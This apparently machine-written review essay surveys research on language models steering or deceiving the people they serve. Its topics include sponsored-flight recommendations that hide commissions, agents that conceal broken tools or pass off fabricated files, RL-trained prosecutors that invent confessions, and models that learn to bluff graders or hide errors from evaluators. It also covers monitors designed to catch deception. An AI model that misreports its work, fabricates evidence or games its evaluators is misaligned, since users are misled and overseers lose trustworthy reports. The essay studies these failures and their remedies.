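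Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can be strategically vague but aren't inclined to be. However, the experiment gave them little reason to be vague. Against a receiver fitted to the sender's own messages, a biased sender does best by revealing everything, and the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The models couldn't have worked this out from the prompts, which didn't say how the receiver would interpret their messages. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

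The researchers' first analysis of the hint experiment missed this ability. Their planned decoder took only the first number in each message, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. It then fitted one straight line from those numbers to the states. With b at 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact equilibrium intervals in 80 per cent of its messages, but the decoder found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. After the researchers wrote separate rules for intervals, labels and single numbers, the decoder found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53.

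They also counted correct intervals directly in the text, without a fitted receiver, and the percentages above come from that count. Any program that measures the information in messages has to decode them, and the fitted receiver had decoded these messages incorrectly.

### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied a more familiar conflict of interest. They had 23 models act as assistants on a travel site, with a system prompt that suggested favouring airlines that pay the site a commission. In the first test, the model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

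In the second test, the user asked to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers checked whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and how it described that alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast always mentioned one, and GPT-5.1 did so 81 to 94 per cent of the time. The last three columns below cover only replies that mentioned the alternative. All figures are averages across types of user and, where the researchers varied it, the amount of reasoning.

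| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Didn't disclose the sponsorship | Concealed the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 64% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 2% | 98% | 0% |

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with the same prompts, reports that the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700, an average difference of about $750. A user who knew nothing about the flights except the recommendation would overpay by about $620 on average by following Grok, $375 by following GPT-5.1 and $210 by following Claude. Tossing a coin instead would lead to overpaying by about $375. Compared with a coin toss, Grok's recommendations mislead this user, GPT-5.1's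 make no difference and Claude's help, though honest recommendations would help much more.

Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights. The models steered users by what they recommended, praised and left out. Of these five models, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often and almost never praised it unduly, but it was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. A user who doesn't know about the sponsorship has no reason to discount the advice.

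The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 per cent of the time) than to users who seemed poor (49 per cent). Instructions to serve only the customer lowered the rate for many models, but usually raised it for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, in many cases to over 90 per cent.

In a further test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1 per cent of cases. The other nine models recommended them at least 60 per cent of the time, including GPT-5.1 at 71 per cent. The prompt's condition gave the models a reason to decline, so literal obedience doesn't explain these recommendations.

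### A reproduction and a remedy

Maier and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, running 100 trials per model in each test. They also tried adding short requests to the user's message. The most effective request asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable flight.

| Model | Sponsored flight | Sponsored flight, with the request | Payday lender or loan mentioned |
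|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 73% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 48% | 8% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 45% | 1% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 0% | 100% |
| Magistral Small | 34% | 1% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29% | 0% | 93% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17% | 0% | 79% |

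The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests. Another request, to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not discuss sponsorship, lowered the average for the open-weight models from 46.9 to 2.4 per cent without any table, compared with 1.0 per cent with the table. Most of the effect therefore probably came from stating a criterion that left the model little discretion. Such a criterion is easy to state when the user wants the lowest price, but much harder when the user needs advice on which product is better. A table does let the user check the model's choice, if it lists every option.

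By comparison, a system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer lowered its rate from 45 to 26 per cent.

The exact rates depend on which model judges the replies. On the same replies from the ten open-weight models, GPT-4o counted 47 per cent as recommending the sponsored flight, gpt-oss-120b counted 65 per cent and GPT-4o mini 71 per cent. The effect of the table request was similar under all three judges. In an early run, the judge used up its word allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no verdicts, and the measured rate was 4.7 per cent.

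The payday loan figures need more caution. Maier and colleagues counted any reply containing certain lenders' names or phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would also count. After reading 30 replies, they put the error rate from this method below 2 per cent, but even if none of those replies contained an error, the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

### Sponsorship that the model may not know about

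In the flight tests, the system prompt told the model who the sponsors were. An agent that searches or shops through outside tools may not have this information. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for advertising in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Advertising was rare. Of 101,363 open servers, 579 showed some evidence of ads, and 226 returned ads when the researchers called the servers' tools.

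Only 9.3 per cent of the 6,499 ads they examined carried an explicit sponsored label. They also looked for the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship and separation from ordinary results. Forty-two per cent of the ads had none of these five elements. Nearly two thirds of the links hid their destination. The ads changed with the topic and with whether the user wanted to buy something, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same.

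A model that serves only its user can therefore present a paid recommendation as neutral. Even if the recommendation is labelled, the user sees the label only if the model repeats it, and the flight tests suggest that many models would not. Pouryousef and colleagues propose putting each item's sponsorship details in a separate data field, which the user's program can display whatever the model writes. The proposal relies on the servers' operators to fill in the field honestly, though an auditor could check it against the links.

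### Persuasion measured by the sender's gain

Other researchers have given models an explicit aim and measured how well the models achieve it. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, define persuasion gain as the sender's payoff after its message minus the payoff it would get if the receiver acted on its prior belief alone. For the best policy the professor can commit to, the gain is 2/3.

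In one set of experiments, a model argued for a contested claim to Llama-3.1-8B, which gave its stance on a scale from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1 moved that stance toward the claim by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it by 0.14 and 1.04 points, and GPT-4o by 0.06 and 0.62. The four other senders moved it by at most 0.06 points with one message and 0.44 over three rounds.

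It isn't clear how much of this is information design. A rational receiver's beliefs must average to its prior, so if its stance changed in proportion to its belief, the average gain would be zero. The jumps between the seven answers allow some gain, as the judge's threshold did for the prosecutor. But the gain also depended heavily on the receiver. One message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, over six times as much as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. The measure probably reflects the receiver's suggestibility as well as the sender's skill, and it doesn't show whether the receiver was better off.

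Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward for persuading Llama-3.1-8B. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Against Mistral-7B, which it hadn't trained against, the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) follows the theory more closely. Both the sender and the receiver are language models, the states and messages are text, and an algorithm searches for prompts that improve each agent's strategy. He and colleagues point out that this method puts the sender's signalling rule into the receiver's prompt. The receiver therefore knows the rule without having to trust the sender's description of it, unlike the receivers in He and colleagues' own experiments.

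Language can also influence a receiver in ways that a signalling policy doesn't capture. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the standard model. The sender first chooses a message, such as a slogan, that doesn't depend on the state but shifts the receiver's prior. The receiver then updates correctly from that inaccurate prior.

In the letter example, suppose a brochure convinces the recruiter that two in five students are strong, when the true share is one in three. The professor can then recommend two thirds of the weak students instead of half, and the recruiter will still hire everyone with a letter. The professor's payoff rises from 2/3 to 7/9, and the recruiter's falls from 0 to −1/9. The recruiter knows the letter policy and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but still loses because the brochure overstated the share of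 strong students.

### Failures that go unreported

Agents also misreport their own work, even when nobody has asked them to favour anything. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't properly complete, for example because a tool was broken. When the file-reading tools failed, the models answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5 per cent of cases on average, with rates ranging from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2.

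When asked to download a document that didn't exist, the models on average made up a file and passed it off as the real one 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and zero for GPT-5, which often wrote a substitute file too but labelled it as synthetic. Guo and colleagues attribute GPT-5's better record on this task to OpenAI's measures against deception. Those measures don't seem to have worked on every task, since GPT-5 also didn't disclose that a file was unreadable 62.5 per cent of the time.

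Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, and an agent that may reply only with A, B, C or D cannot report that it couldn't open a file. Removing the format requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for DeepSeek, from 95 to 72.5 per cent for Kimi K2 and from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent for GLM-4.5. The restricted format therefore explains part of the problem, but not the failures that remained unreported without it. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems also helped, but the rate of unreported failures was still 25 to 50 per cent.

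In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how such behaviour changes with circumstances. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and one that added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to escape checks, or a conflict between goals. Another model judged whether the agent had misrepresented what it knew. The table gives the percentage of runs judged deceptive in the neutral version, then in the altered one.

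| Model | Reporting on tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19, 78 | 7, 44 | 51, 99 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24, 81 | 4, 22 | 22, 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5, 46 | 11, 27 | 6, 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2, 37 | 2, 32 | 2, 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7, 67 | 13, 28 | 55, 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11, 36 | 22, 68 | 53, 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9, 36 | 20, 64 | 58, 83 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6, 55 | 5, 40 | 3, 100 |
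| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5, 27 | 2, 11 | 33, 94 |

A low deception rate under neutral conditions did not reliably predict a low rate under inducement, most clearly for Grok 4.5 on long tasks. In the tool-use tasks, incentives had the strongest effect on eight of the nine models. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7 per cent with one inducement to 19.3 per cent with all four, because it refused more often. Xu and colleagues suggest that combining the inducements made the wrongdoing easier to recognise.

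Some inducements are close to orders to deceive. In one example, an agent must assess an insurance claim, but the department requires it to keep the original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that complies may be showing obedience more than a tendency to deceive.

### Why the results differ

Part of the contradiction comes from how the studies score advice. The abstract game measures what a receiver fitted to the sender's messages could learn, while the flight tests measure what happens to someone who follows the advice. By the first measure, Grok's flight recommendations alone remove about 34 per cent of the uncertainty about which flight is cheaper, Claude's about 14 per cent and GPT-5.1's none. Grok's advice is the worst of the three to follow but also the most informative, because a user who knew how it tends to recommend could book the other flight and get the cheaper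 one 83 per cent of the time.

The rest of the explanation is conjecture. Models may shade their advice in much the same way in both settings, but this would do more damage when the receiver has to choose between two options. When a model reports a value on a scale from 0 to 1, it can add its bias to the true value and still leave the receiver able to recover the truth. If it adds a similar bonus to its assessment of a sponsored flight, its recommendation either stays the same or switches to the worse flight, and the user can't tell which happened.

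Another possibility is that the booking assistants were mainly obeying the operator. A model trying to maximise the company's income should respond to the size of the commission. Maier and colleagues found that raising it from 1 to 20 per cent changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by about 80 points. This suggests a general tendency to favour sponsors, limited by what the user can afford. But obedience can't fully explain the results, because the same instruction produced rates from 28 to 83 per cent across the five models in the first table of flight results.

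The abstract game also gave the model little to omit, because the state was a single number and the model had to send a message about it. A travel assistant or an agent with a broken tool has many facts to choose from, and can mislead by leaving one out. The models may be less likely to state a false fact about a flight than to omit a true one about its sponsor. Xu and colleagues found less deception under inducement in software work, where tests can expose a false claim, than in medicine, law or finance. This may be because models make fewer false claims when others can check them, but the tasks differed in other ways too.

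Two changes to the experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could give the booking assistant a payoff formula that includes the commission, without asking it to favour anyone. If it stopped favouring sponsors, obedience would become the more likely explanation. Researchers could also give the sender in the abstract game several facts to report and an operator's request to steer the receiver. If the sender started leaving facts out, its openness in the original game would be weak evidence of how it advises real users.

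## Training language models to persuade

The booking assistants in the flight tests had a system prompt that suggested favouring sponsors. A model can also acquire a sender's bias from training, without such an instruction. If the reward depends on what a receiver or a grader comes to believe, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to send any message that produces the rewarded belief, whether or not the message is true.

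*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a model reviews a computer program and answers either that it is correct or that it has a bug. To report a bug, the model must supply an input on which the program fails. It earns a reward r if the program does fail on that input and nothing otherwise. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the answer "correct" always earns a reward b.

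Suppose the program has a bug and the model can find a working input with probability p. If the model reports the bug, its average reward is pr, where r is the reward for a report with a working input. If it bluffs by calling the program correct, its reward is always b. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those with rewards above the group's average, so it tends to teach the model to bluff when pr is less than b. One model started with p = 0.735, so if r and b are both 1, its average reward is 0.735 for honesty and 1 for bluffing.

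In the experiments, no model ended up mostly bluffing when pr/b was above 1. Some models also stayed honest when it was slightly below 1, because they got better at proving their answers before bluffing became common. But too large a reward for bug reports caused the opposite error. At pr/b = 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

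In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in the Old Bailey trials that Cheng and colleagues had broken down into lists of evidence. The prosecutor (the sender) sees the list and should argue only from it. The juror, another language model, doesn't see the list. After each of three rounds, the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty. The sender's reward is the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The reward doesn't depend on whether the defendant is guilty. The prompt tells the sender to be honest about what it presents.

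A neutral juror started with a 0.5 belief in guilt, and a stubborn one started at 0.1 with instructions to demand overwhelming proof. Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the stubborn juror's belief by an average of 0.49, and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 steps of training, both models averaged 0.86 out of a possible 0.9, which left this juror about 96 per cent sure of guilt. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

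A rational juror's beliefs would average to its prior, so if one defendant in ten really were guilty, the average shift would be zero. Even the untrained models shifted this juror's beliefs much more, probably partly because the juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only some of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was true. The experiment therefore shows what a sender learns when its receiver allows for the possibility that it is omitting evidence but not that it is making evidence up.

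In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and mentioned that there was no eyewitness or confession. In the second round, the trained Qwen3-4B presented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the list, and the video could not have existed because the trials in the collection ended in 1913.

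After training, Qwen3-4B used false information in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73 per cent of games against the neutral one, probably because the stubborn juror demanded decisive proof, which the real evidence often didn't provide. A high standard of proof doesn't protect a receiver that can't check the proof, and the sender can use the receiver's explanation of what is missing to decide what to invent.

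Wei and colleagues also had a model look for 42 persuasion tactics in each game. They classed 11 as misaligned because they distort the facts or put improper pressure on the juror, for example by dictating what probability it should hold. Training raised the number of different misaligned tactics per game by more than 25 per cent. People who reviewed the model's labels for 30 games agreed with 95 per cent of them, but they saw the labels before judging for themselves, which may have raised the agreement.

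The habit carried over to two games outside the training, in which the sender promotes a house viewing or gives nutrition advice, and Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled in them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern with simulated audiences. Training that raised sales by 6.3 per cent also raised deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent, and training that raised vote share by 4.9 per cent also raised disinformation by 22.3 per cent, even with explicit instructions to stay truthful.

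*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and prompting raised it by up to 27 per cent. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Cheng and You's training also made a small model more persuasive.

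### Which tactics earned the reward

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to find which tactics correlated with larger belief shifts, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the sender. Misrepresenting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and giving false information had some of the strongest positive correlations. Logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point) also correlated positively. The sender could therefore have improved by arguing better, but the reward did not favour this over making things up.

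These correlations don't prove that the tactics worked. A sender may tell the juror that the probability of guilt is over 90 per cent because the juror already seems convinced.

### Lying or failing to notice

A model that invents evidence may know that it is doing so, which Wei and colleagues call deception, or it may have lost track of what was on the list, which they call hallucination. To tell the two apart, they collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models from each stage whether the claims were true. They asked either directly, with the evidence visible, or in the middle of the trial, where the model was still the prosecutor but had to answer truthfully.

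As training went on, the models invented claims that were easier to recognise as false. But given the same claims, models from later in training were worse at recognising them as false, and all the models did worse when they were still playing the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was not deliberate.

That seems plausible, but the test can't show whether it is true. All the claims in the test were false, so a model that had only become more inclined to answer "true" would have produced the same pattern. A model that is still playing the prosecutor may also keep repeating the claims it made in that role. The harm to the juror is the same either way, as it is for the recruiter who relies on a sincere but mistaken professor.

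### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

The first remedy was a prompt that defined all 42 tactics and prohibited the misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, it reduced the number of misaligned tactics per game by 6.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 13.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Wei and colleagues then added training on 614 clean demonstrations. With demonstrations from the model itself, the reductions were 19.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 27.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B. With demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, they were 45.1 and 16.4 per cent, respectively.

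These gains faded once the models were trained for belief shift, though the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more truthful. In one game, Qwen3-4B's reasoning included a promise to make no false claims, but its argument relied on a letter it had invented. The argument dated the letter two days before the assault but described the gap as a week. It also presented the letter as a threat by the defendant, although the invented text was a threat against him. These contradictions look more like confusion than a careful lie.

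The second remedy changed the reward. The sender lost 0.3 for each misaligned tactic it used in a game.

| Training | Change in misaligned tactics per game: 4B, 8B | Change in belief shift: 4B, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only, basic prompt | more than +25%, more than +25% | +76%, +132% |
| Penalty and guidance | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| Penalty, guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

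The penalty therefore removed much of the gain in persuasiveness, and good demonstrations recovered some of it, especially for the larger model. With all three measures, the small models had about the same trade-off between persuasion and misalignment as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. In the stolen-clothes case, Qwen3-4B trained this way raised the juror's belief to 0.82 in two rounds without the confession or the video.

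Penalties reduced coercive tactics more than they reduced distortion of the facts. This may be partly because Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 for using false information whether a sender made one false claim or six, so a sender that made fewer false claims got the same penalty unless it stopped making them altogether.

### Why better detection didn't help

Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabricated claims while rewarding them for shifting beliefs. The models became almost perfect at recognising fabrications but used nearly as many misaligned tactics as before. Penalties reduced the misaligned tactics but did not make the models much better at recognising fabrications.

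Detection training teaches the sender to identify false claims, but those claims still receive as much reward as before. The professor in the letter example likewise always knew which students were weak. Bottman and Oblomkov found further evidence that knowing the truth isn't enough to prevent bluffing. In one of their logic tasks, a simple classifier could still extract the correct answer from the internal activity of models that had learned to bluff. Detection might still help a model that is trained to be accurate but makes mistakes, but the reward in this experiment did not favour accuracy.

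### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

The same problem can arise in ordinary training from human feedback, where people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions become the reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people see only part of what the model did.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an attempt works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −6, because she won't know to fix it. Trying openly is then worth 1 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 3/4 chance that it didn't try. Not trying is worth 0, so she values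 an empty log at −1.5. Hiding errors then looks worth (6 − 1.5)/2 = 2.25 to her, more than the 1 for trying openly, so training favours it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

The other failure comes from too little trust. Suppose an installation always works and is worth 6, but the log normally omits it. If the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, she rates it at 3. A long, detailed log proves the success but wastes time worth 1 to her, so she rates it at 5. Training then favours the detailed log, although the user would be better off with the silent one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. If she thought a silent log meant success with a probability above 5/6, the detailed log would lose its advantage, but an assistant that skipped the work would get the same rating as one that did it.

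They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not actually the best, and the best policy doesn't look best. The theorem assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no added noise. For any policy,

apparent payoff − true payoff = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent payoff and a lower true payoff than the best policy, so the difference between apparent and true payoff is larger for it. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate.

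An evaluator who knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly would not have this problem, because she would recognise the silent log as a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. (An assistant that shares the user's goal may also limit what she sees, but it does so to help her choose, not to raise its rating.)

Another approach is to correct the ratings for what the evaluator believed when she gave them. In four small tests, this correction led to the best policy three times, while the ordinary method never did. The correction can't always work, because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. No number of ratings can therefore show how she values each case. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea by representing the evaluator's beliefs as a list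 of features of the AI's behaviour.

### Human and simulated evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. When the reward came from general chat preferences, training raised approval of the story answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed their accuracy. Evaluators accepted 70.2 per cent of wrong answers, up from 46.7 per cent. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and correctness again changed little. The model learned to write programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

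The results for the stories now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that training cut the stories, typically about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, to 482 tokens, so the sender usually didn't know the answer. It also reports that the model that supplied the reward saw no story at all, so that model couldn't have recognised the right answer.

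Chandna and colleagues repeated one version with the full text, a different model and instructions to reason first. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower than with the full text, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues reply that people with little time can't check long documents either, and that many companies also cut texts short. The programming results may be sounder, since training cut only about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions.

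Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that feedback can reward models for misleading people, which Carroll had already helped to demonstrate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The models learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error earned worse ratings.

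In another setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. When a car dealer can't tell sceptical buyers from naive ones, the sceptical buyers partly protect the naive ones, but a chatbot can often tell from the conversation which kind of user it has. Because the chatbot can limit its harmful advice to a few users, its average score on a safety test may hardly change.

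Williams and colleagues tried filtering the training data to remove conversations that another model judged harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on safety tests.

### Grading the record as well as the result

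An evaluator that sees more of the work can remove some of these incentives. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that reads the agent's full record and a fixed verifier that checks the monitor's criticisms. The monitor receives a reward of c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else. Verified criticisms reduce the agent's reward.

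If the verifier is perfect and the penalties exceed the gain from deception, both the agent and the monitor are honest in every equilibrium. An imperfect verifier can also work. The correct report scores at least c more than a wrong one, and errors of up to ε in each score can narrow that gap by up to 2ε. The monitor therefore still prefers the correct report if ε is below c/2, but the penalties must also be large enough to allow for the errors.

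In tests on small models, this method reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0 per cent more than the best alternative. Success without deception was 15.3 per cent higher in a search task and 39.8 per cent higher in a shopping task. But the theorem requires the limit on errors to hold for every criticism the monitor could write. The monitor is a sender whose reward depends on convincing the verifier, so it may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes, much as the critic in Kenton and colleagues' early runs won with long objections.

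*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an agent is rewarded for matching an evaluator's answers and can predict the evaluator's mistakes, its best policy is to repeat them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on another model's verdicts eventually learned to get a "yes" from that evaluator for wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse.
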